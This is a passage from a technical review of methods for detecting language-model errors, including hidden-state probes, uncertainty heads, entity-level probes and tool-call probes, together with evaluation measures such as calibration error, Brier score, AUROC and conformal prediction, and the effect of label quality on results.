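The paper's figures support a narrower claim than its conclusion that structured, compressed features are more robust. Most of the compressed features did worse on new formats than the averaged hidden state, which has thousands of coordinates. Internal variance was the only clear winner. The runner-up, at 0.661, was the volume spanned by the layers' states, which is one of the three components of internal variance. It had averaged only 0.529 across the five models when training and test data matched.

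Srey and colleagues warn against taking that improvement at face value. A linear probe on a single number can only keep the number's ranking or reverse it. If the training data are noisy, the probe may learn the wrong direction, while a probe trained on another dataset may happen to learn the right one. The same instability could explain AUROCs well below 0.5, such as entropy's 0.389.

In a repeat of the test on Gemma 3 12B, raw features again lost much of their lead on new formats. But the ranking of the features changed substantially and none was clearly best, so a team can't assume that internal variance will be the best choice for its own model.

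### Probe size, prompts and labels

Srey and colleagues tried two larger probes, a neural network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network. They improved results for weak features with few numbers, such as internal variance, but added little for hidden states or attention and generally made transfer worse.

The prompt affected how well the probes worked. On multiple-choice questions, the probes were usually worst at ranking answers when the model had to write one sentence of reasoning first, even though this didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Longer reasoning partly restored the probes' performance. The researchers suspect that a single sentence adds stock phrases with little information about correctness. On a set of mathematics problems, though, reasoning improved both Gemma's answers and the probes. The researchers recommend direct answers as a default because these are stable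 and take less computation.

The training labels also affected how well the probes worked. A common shortcut is to mark answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. On science questions, one version of ROUGE agreed with a human marker only 55% of the time, while a language model agreed 94% of the time. On trivia, the figures were 85% and 98%. Probes trained on the language model's labels had the highest AUROC. They had an advantage because the same kind of label served as the ground truth, but the agreement with a human marker suggests that these labels were better.

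### Why long texts are harder

A short answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a single sentence in a biography can mix true and false claims. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and taught at Oxford," only the last claim is false, so one label for the whole sentence would do little to help a reader decide what to check.

To train a probe on such text, a team has to split it into separate claims, check each one, and record which tokens state it. Checking takes a lot of work because a page can contain dozens of claims, and each may need its own search. Matching tokens to claims can also be hard, since one sentence often contains several claims.

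Hidden states contain usable information about individual claims. Srey and colleagues cite 2025 work by Han and colleagues, who found that simple linear probes detect factual errors in long answers. These probes also worked on text from other models and about other people and things.

### Uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built a more elaborate probe for claims, which they call an uncertainty head. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 10 million parameters. It runs beside the frozen language model and works as follows:

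1. For each token, it receives the weights that every attention head gives to the few tokens just before it, and the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens.
2. A smaller network compresses these numbers, and an extra input marks the tokens that belong to the claim in question.
3. The transformer processes the sequence, so its output for each token can depend on the surrounding text.
4. It averages the outputs over the claim's tokens and converts the average into a probability that the claim is wrong.

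For training data, a language model wrote biographies of fairly famous people. GPT-4o then split them into claims and judged each one. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100.

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head only on biographies and tested it on eight topics. They report the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random score has an area equal to the share of claims that are wrong, so figures from different topics aren't directly comparable. The results below are for Mistral 7B.

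| Topic | Random | Best score without training | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Lookback ratios | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
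| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The head did best on every topic except landmarks. A head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English, also worked in other languages. It scored 0.44 on German biographies and 0.54 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.15 and 0.23 for random scores.

The choice of inputs mattered as much as the architecture. On held-out biographies, a head that used attention and probabilities scored 0.642, and one that used only hidden states scored 0.582. Adding hidden states to the first head lowered its score to 0.589. Heads with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those with attention sometimes had not overfit after ten.

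Attention features seem to work much better on new topics than on new formats. The eight topics all use the same format, a long answer to a request such as "Tell me about the landmark", whereas the results on short questions, where attention was close to guessing, came from new formats. The comparable figure from Srey and colleagues is the AUROC of 0.774 on new datasets in the same format.

### Invented names and dates

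An uncertainty head can score a claim only after the model has finished writing it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, and scored every token as the model wrote it. Entities are easier to label than claims because they occupy specific tokens.

Five models answered prompts designed to produce many details. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in their answers, searched the web for each, and marked it as supported or not. Its labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

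The basic probe is a logistic regression on hidden states near the end of the network. Its training has to deal with phrases in which only one token is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the final "02". The loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for whole phrases:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i · ℓ(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s ℓ(y_s, max_{i∈s} p_i)

Here p_i is the probe's probability that token i belongs to an invented entity, y is the label of a token i or phrase s, and ℓ is the usual log loss. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere. Suppose an invented date has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first term penalises each of the low scores by 2.30 before weighting, although those tokens may be harmless. The second uses only the highest score and gives the whole phrase a penalty of 0.11. During training ω rises from 0 to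 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the language model's weights. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
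| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The training data included long factual answers and trivia, but no medical prompts or mathematics. The medical result is another sign that probes can handle new topics in a familiar format. The mathematics result is more surprising, given how badly trivia probes did on word problems. It may be partly because this probe reads the whole solution, while the earlier ones read only the question. Length may also play a part. The score for a solution is the highest of its token scores, so a longer solution has more chances to get a high score, and longer solutions may be wrong more often.

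Obeso and colleagues also directly compared training on short and long answers, using Llama 3.1 8B. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text, and training on more trivia questions didn't close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. Trivia therefore can't fully replace long text as training data, even though long text is expensive to label.

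Even the best probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 correct entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 invented entities and 8 correct ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false. When the researchers used a probe to make the model abstain from answering short factual questions, they could not meaningfully reduce false answers without losing about half of the correct ones. The method can also miss a sentence that wrongly connects two real entities, since neither is invented.

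The adapters also change the model's output, which is a drawback. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model nearly removed this effect. With the penalty, the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.890, compared with 0.894 for the standard adapters.

In computer programs, locating errors is also harder than detecting them. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared incorrect programs with automatically repaired versions to identify the faulty lines. In the best setting, probes recognised incorrect programs with an AUROC of 0.90. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. In programs already known to be wrong, however, the three lines that a probe ranked as most suspicious included a fault 81% of the time in the best setting. A programmer could therefore use one probe to decide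 which programs to check and another to decide which lines to check first.

### Probes trained on short answers, tested on long ones

A team without labelled long texts might still want to use a probe trained on public question sets. Srey and colleagues tested this by training probes on all seven of their datasets together, about 7,000 answers, and applying them to long answers about 500 people, places, works and events. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split the answers into claims, and GPT-5.4 mini judged them. (Gemini had been a good marker of short answers, but in a check of 104 claims about books it called every one true.)

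For comparison, they trained other probes on 256 labelled claims from one set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight remaining groups of claims.

| Signal | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on short answers* | | | |
| Last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
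| Average of three probes | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| *Trained on 256 biography claims* | | | |
| Last hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Internal variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
| *Without training* | | | |
| Token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore, five samples | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

The average of three probes combines internal variance, lookback ratios and the highest token probabilities at every layer. It roughly matched semantic entropy but needed only one answer from the model. Srey and colleagues therefore recommend such probes as a starting point for teams without their own labels.

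Token entropy is a tougher comparison because it did about as well as the best probes on all three models. It also needs only one answer and requires no training or access to hidden states. Internal variance includes entropy as one of its three numbers. On this evidence, a probe trained on short answers adds little to what the output probabilities show about a long answer.

Performance also varies widely between topics, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3 8B, the best probe trained on short answers had an AUROC of 0.801 on movies and 0.618 on events. For Gemma, internal variance scored 0.698 on inventions and 0.513 on books. The result for books is imprecise because only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims were wrong.

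These figures are much lower than those of Obeso and colleagues, who trained their probes on thousands of labelled long answers on many subjects. The two studies used different labels and units of text, so their AUROCs aren't strictly comparable. Still, 256 claims from biographies seem too few to train a probe for long answers in general. They were enough for biographies, where a probe on the last hidden state of Qwen3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.782.

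### Reading a second model's states

Users of a rented model can't see its hidden states, but they can give its text to an open-weight model and probe that model instead. Srey and colleagues tested this on the same claims. The open-weight model, which they call a surrogate, reads the finished text. A probe trained on the surrogate's own short answers then scores each claim. The table gives the average AUROC over the same eight groups.

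| Model that wrote the text | Model that the probe reads | Internal variance | Average of three probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.681 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | 0.617 | 0.625 |

A model with half as many parameters did at least as well as the one that generated the text. The small differences mean little given standard errors of about 0.01, but there is no sign that the generating model's hidden states are necessary. The choice of surrogate model does matter, since lookback ratios computed with Gemma on Qwen's text had an AUROC of only 0.441.

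Obeso and colleagues found a similar result for invented entities. When they applied their probes to text from another model, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, perhaps because larger models store more facts. Both results raise the question of whether a probe detects a model's uncertainty about its own answer or only measures how plausible the text looks.

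### Training on artificial uncertainty

Labels that are easy to obtain can still be unhelpful. If a model answers nearly all the available questions correctly, a probe has few mistakes to train on and learns to predict success almost every time. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried to solve this by damaging a copy of the model, either by applying dropout to its attention layers or by training it to get some easy questions wrong (unlearning). They trained a linear probe on the damaged copy's hidden states, then applied it to the original model.

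The training set contained 1,000 easy questions, which the intact models answered with over 90% accuracy. The tests used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, and the science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. The amount of damage was chosen without using any difficult questions, by finding the amount that made the probe's predictions on easy questions vary the most.

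The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained using dropout, both reading the hidden state after the answer. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Model and test | Model's accuracy | Brier score: ordinary | Brier score: dropout | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 25% | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55% | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.591 | 0.574 |
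| Gemma 3 12B, GPQA | 32% | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.486 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 37% | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro | 53% | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.732 | 0.694 |

Dropout improved every Brier score but lowered the AUROC in five of the six rows. It mainly made the probe less overconfident, without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For probes that read the state before the answer, the AUROC usually rose but stayed below 0.6.

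Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the dropout probe's score in eight of the 12 combinations of model, test and probe position. On easy questions, dropout made the Brier score worse in five of six cases because it made the probe underconfident. Unlearning usually did less harm on these questions, but it takes much more computation. Artificial uncertainty may help a team that has no difficult questions, but it isn't a substitute for them.

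### Tool calls

Agents often act by calling tools, such as a loan calculator, and a wrong call can do damage before anyone reads the result. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained probes to catch wrong calls before the system runs them. The probe combines last-layer hidden states from the start of the tool's name, the arguments (averaged), and the closing bracket. A small neural network turns these into a probability that the call is wrong.

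The tests used up to 2,411 calls per model in areas such as arithmetic, personal finance and health. A call counted as wrong if its name or arguments differed from those of a reference call, so some equivalent calls may have been mislabeled as wrong. The alternative method sampled three calls and checked whether they agreed.

| Model | Wrong calls caught: probe | Wrong calls caught: sampling | Warnings that were right: probe | Warnings that were right: sampling |
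|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 73% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 45% | 34% | 99% |

As the table shows, Healy and colleagues' probe catches more wrong calls than sampling does only on Qwen, where two thirds of its warnings are false. They write that it catches more for every model, but that comparison uses the probe's average over correct and wrong calls. On Qwen, the probe's overall accuracy was 74%, while accepting every call would have been right 83% of the time. The probe is much faster than sampling because it needs no extra calls, but sampling was better on both measures for the other two models.

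## How is an uncertainty signal tested?

How well an uncertainty signal appears to work can depend heavily on the measure, as the results for Healy and colleagues' tool-call probe showed. The appropriate measure depends on whether the user wants a probability, a list of predictions to check, or a range for a numerical outcome. All of these tests also need labels showing which predictions were right, and for language models those labels are often unreliable.

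### Probabilities

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) · |accuracy(B_s) − confidence(B_s)|

Here B_s is the set of predictions in bin s, and N is the number of predictions. Suppose two methods score the same ten predictions, six of which are right:

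| Prediction | Outcome | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Right | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Right | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Right | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 5 | Right | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 7 | Right | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 8 | Wrong | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 9 | Wrong | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 10 | Wrong | 0.37 | 0.81 |

With two confidence bins split at 0.5, method A has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 because average confidence equals accuracy in each bin. In the upper bin, average confidence is 0.8 and four out of five answers are right. In the lower bin, average confidence is 0.4 and two out of five are right. Method B's predictions all fall in the upper bin, with an average confidence of 0.92, but only 60% are right, so its ECE is 0.32.

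The result depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, method A's ECE rises to 0.24, largely because prediction 6 now has a bin to itself, while method B's stays at 0.32. ECE also has a more basic weakness, which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. A method that always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect ECE.

The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

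Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Method A scores 0.238 and method B 0.305, where lower is better. Always answering 0.6 would score 0.24, so method A is hardly better than a constant. The score is the variance of the outcomes (0.24 here), minus a term that grows as the method better separates likely from unlikely successes, plus a term that grows as calibration worsens. Both terms are zero for the constant.

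Negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p for the outcome that occurred, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.9999 doubles its log-likelihood penalty from 4.6 to 9.2, but increases its Brier penalty only from 0.98 to 1.00. A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average negative log-likelihood.

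### Choosing what to check

A user who sends doubtful cases to a person mainly wants few errors among the rest. A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among the predictions kept (the risk) against the share kept (the coverage), with the most confident predictions kept first.

| Predictions kept | Errors with method A | Errors with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 8 | 38% | 25% |
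| 10 | 40% | 40% |

Averaging the risk over all ten levels gives the area under the curve, which is 0.43 for method A and 0.13 for method B. Random ranking would average 0.40 and ideal ranking 0.11. Method A does much worse than method B on this measure, although it does better on ECE and the Brier score.

Method A does worse than random on this measure, although its AUROC of 0.54 is slightly better than chance. This is because the area gives extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, and method A's most confident prediction is wrong. Agnimo and colleagues compare results across datasets with different error rates using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is the share of the possible improvement over random ranking that a method achieves. The ratio is 0.94 for method B and −0.09 for method A.

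Method B would be the better starting point for most purposes, because calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Mapping its five highest scores to 1, the next two to 0.5 and the rest to 0 keeps the predictions in order and cuts the Brier score to 0.05. The best order-preserving map for method A only reaches 0.20. (A real team would have to fit the map on other examples, and would gain less.)

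Such repairs may fail under distribution shift. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by one number chosen on held-out data. It calibrated image classifiers well on undistorted pictures, but calibration error grew considerably as they blurred or otherwise distorted the pictures. Ensembles stayed better calibrated. Calibration remains a problem for newer signals too, since the probes that Srey and colleagues tested in 2026 were poorly calibrated even without a shift.

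### Intervals

For a numerical prediction, the basic test is whether intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes do so. Coverage here means the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, not the share of predictions kept. Interval width matters too, because a method could reach exactly 90% coverage by giving nine predictions in ten an infinite interval and the tenth an empty one. Widths can be compared fairly only between methods with about the same coverage.

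Negative log-likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution. Under the formula given for NGBoost, a prediction that is off by ten weeks gets a penalty of 2.8 if its standard deviation is ten weeks, but 50 if its standard deviation is one week. One overconfident prediction can therefore outweigh a dozen reasonable ones, which is a reason to report the continuous ranked probability score as well.

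### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any uncertainty score into intervals with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the model, and set aside n calibration examples that it has not seen.
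2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when outcome y fits the model's prediction for x badly, such as the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Compute the score for each calibration example, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, include every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The resulting set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. With 19 calibration bearings and a target of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 12 weeks, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 12 weeks. The new bearing's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest.

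An internal signal u(x), such as the spread of a forest's trees, can make the interval's width depend on the input. Dividing each error by u(x) gives the score |y − f(x)| / u(x), and the interval becomes f(x) ± q·u(x). If q is 2, a bearing with a tree spread of 3 weeks gets an interval of ±6 weeks, and one with a spread of 8 weeks gets ±16 weeks.

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. It requires only that the calibration and test scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee would also hold if u(x) were replaced with a random number, so correct coverage isn't evidence that an internal signal is informative. A good signal makes the intervals narrower or makes coverage vary less across kinds of input.

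For classification, the method returns a set of labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a classifier whose raw output is a distance from a dividing plane rather than a probability. A set with one label indicates a confident prediction, a set with several indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means the input is too unusual for any label.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses a score from a language model's internal representations to select a set of sampled answers that should contain at least one acceptable answer. If none of the samples is acceptable for 20% of questions, coverage (the share of questions whose set contains an acceptable answer) cannot exceed 80% at any score threshold.

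The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs. Suppose 90% of bearings are of a common type with 96% coverage and the rest are of a rare type with 36%. Overall coverage is 90%, but someone who owns the rare type and expects 90% coverage gets only 36%. This happens because errors are larger for some inputs than for others, while q is the same for all. Guaranteeing coverage for each input is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

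Coverage also varies with the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when no scores are tied. With a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 100 calibration examples and 1 for 1,000.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new scores no longer resemble the calibration scores. If errors follow a normal distribution and a heavier workload doubles their size, intervals calibrated to contain 90% of outcomes contain only 59%. The intervals look the same as before, so the user can discover the problem only by collecting new outcomes.

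### Word overlap and answer length

Researchers have often used ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account, to label a language model's answers right or wrong. Its usual form is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the answer's words that match the reference and the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is "Hartford", the correct answer "The capital of Connecticut is the city of Hartford" has one matching word out of nine and scores 0.2, so it is labelled wrong at a common threshold of 0.3. The incorrect answer "5 May 1820" scores 0.67 against the reference "5 May 1821" and is labelled right.

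In *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025), three people rated each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B. The raters agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed, so ROUGE-L's usual precision may be higher.

They then re-evaluated several uncertainty scores under both kinds of label. The table gives the average AUROC on three sets of questions.

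| Model and score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B: EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral 7B: semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore, which measures the spread of hidden states among sampled answers, outperforms semantic entropy on both models when ROUGE-L grades the answers, but does worse on both when the judge grades them. Its advantage with ROUGE-L apparently came from answer length, with which it had a correlation of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Showing the models five example answers beforehand reduced the discrepancy between the two grading methods, probably because the models then answered in a format closer to the references.

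Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when faulty labels are harmful. If the mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they only pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

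measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

With a and b both at 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.74 and 0.66. The better method still wins.

The ranking can change when the same property affects both the labels and the score. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, with 20 long answers in each group. Length has a true AUROC of 0.58 as an uncertainty score. If the labelling method marks every long answer wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.83. The test then can't distinguish length from a perfect error detector, which would also score 0.83 because it gives low uncertainty to the 20 long answers that are right but labelled wrong.

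Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven ways of labelling answers for correctness, four models and four datasets, and found that the methods' ranking depended on the labels. Answer length was competitive when labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model judged correctness. The relative performance of trained probes also changed a lot with the labels. On 450 answers rated by people, language-model judges agreed most closely with the human ratings.

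They recommend such judges but want researchers to check them against human ratings for each new task. A judge can share a bias with the method it evaluates, especially if the same model is used for both. For instance, a judge that gives higher scores to confident prose could make a method that relies on stated confidence look more accurate than it is.

Length does sometimes predict real errors. Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral even with the judge's labels, slightly better than EigenScore's 0.694 in the same test. Agnimo and colleagues used human labels for RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, and found that the share of Llama 2 13B answers with unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Longer answers have more room for an error, and a single error makes the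 whole answer count as wrong. Within each fifth, length barely predicted errors. A new method should therefore have to outperform length, whichever labels are used.

### Broad comparisons from 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers and the same judge, GPT-4o mini. The averages for each family of methods were close. On Llama 3.2 3B, they were 0.661 for methods that need only text, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities, and 0.659 for those that use internal signals.

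These averages hide large differences among the internal methods. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 14B. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which adjusts for length. Self-evaluation is the probability the model gives to "false" when asked whether its answer is true.

| Method | Questions | Answers from documents | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
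| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Contradictions among samples | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| EigenScore | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

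The last two rows show classifiers trained on hidden states. They perform best on questions, documents, summaries and tool calls, but not on mathematics or code, where signals from the output do as well or better. Two other trained methods in the benchmark, HaloScope and ICR Probe, usually did much worse, so training a classifier isn't enough by itself to get good results.

The test probably overstates how well the trained classifiers work. Li, Fang and colleagues split every dataset into training, validation and test questions, so a classifier can learn from the same kind of questions it is tested on. Srey and colleagues' results suggest that the classifiers would lose much of their lead on questions in a new format.

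Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators, including several internal methods that need no correctness labels. They didn't include a probe trained on correctness, so their results provide little evidence about the best internal methods. The table gives the average AUROC over three older models. The tasks were staying faithful to supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual texts, and declining to describe things that don't exist.

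| Signal | Documents | Short answers | Long texts | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| EigenScore | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
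| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Claim-conditioned probability ignores alternative tokens that would not change a claim's meaning. It was one of the two most dependable methods, and it needs only token probabilities and a small additional model. The attention score is the best internal signal in the table, but it correlates closely with the number of tokens on every task. Agnimo and colleagues suggest this is because the score adds up contributions from each token.

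The Mahalanobis distance was among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. This is probably because the model generates a false answer in its usual way, so the hidden states needn't be unusual.

A method's rank on one task hardly predicted its rank on another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model and 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. A team choosing a method should therefore test candidates on its own task. Results for a different model on the same task are a better guide than results for the same model on a different task.

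### Confident mistakes

Most of these signals fail to detect certain errors. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, note that sampling-based methods miss errors that a model makes consistently because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The model may also assign high token probabilities to these wrong answers.

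Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and eight of the wrong ones look exactly as certain as the right ones. Even if an uncertainty score perfectly separates the other 12 from the right answers, its AUROC can't exceed 0.80. Rejecting those 12 leaves eight errors among 88 answers, or 9%, and a stricter threshold can lower that rate only by luck.

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question, its hidden states might still distinguish the error, but Orgad and colleagues' probes had difficulty identifying such questions. An average over all errors can hide this weakness, so a test should also report the error rate among the most confident answers.

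## Does a probe learn anything beyond the question's difficulty and the visible answer?

A high AUROC, even with reliable labels, doesn't show where a probe gets its information. The probe could do well simply by recognising hard questions. It could also use visible features of the answer, such as its length, or information already in the model's output probabilities. A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't establish the usual claim, expressed in the title of Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, that hidden states contain knowledge about correctness that nobody could get from outside the model.

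A probe that only detects hard questions can help decide which ones to send to a person, but it is useless for choosing the best of several answers to the same question. If the visible text or the output probabilities contain the same information the probe uses, people can get it without access to the hidden states.

### Difficulty

Suppose a model attempts an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score of 0.9 for every attempt at the easy question and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one uses no information about individual attempts, yet its AUROC is 0.90. Pairing each of the ten right attempts with each of the ten wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The score ranks 81 of them correctly, because the right attempt is at the easy question and the wrong one is at the hard question. It ranks one pair incorrectly, because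 the right attempt is at the hard question and the wrong one is at the easy question. The other 18 pairs each come from a single question, so their scores tie and count half, which makes the AUROC (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, turns this into a general formula. The AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, so it can be split into the average for pairs from the same question and the average for pairs from different questions. If λ is the share of pairs from the same question, then

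AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

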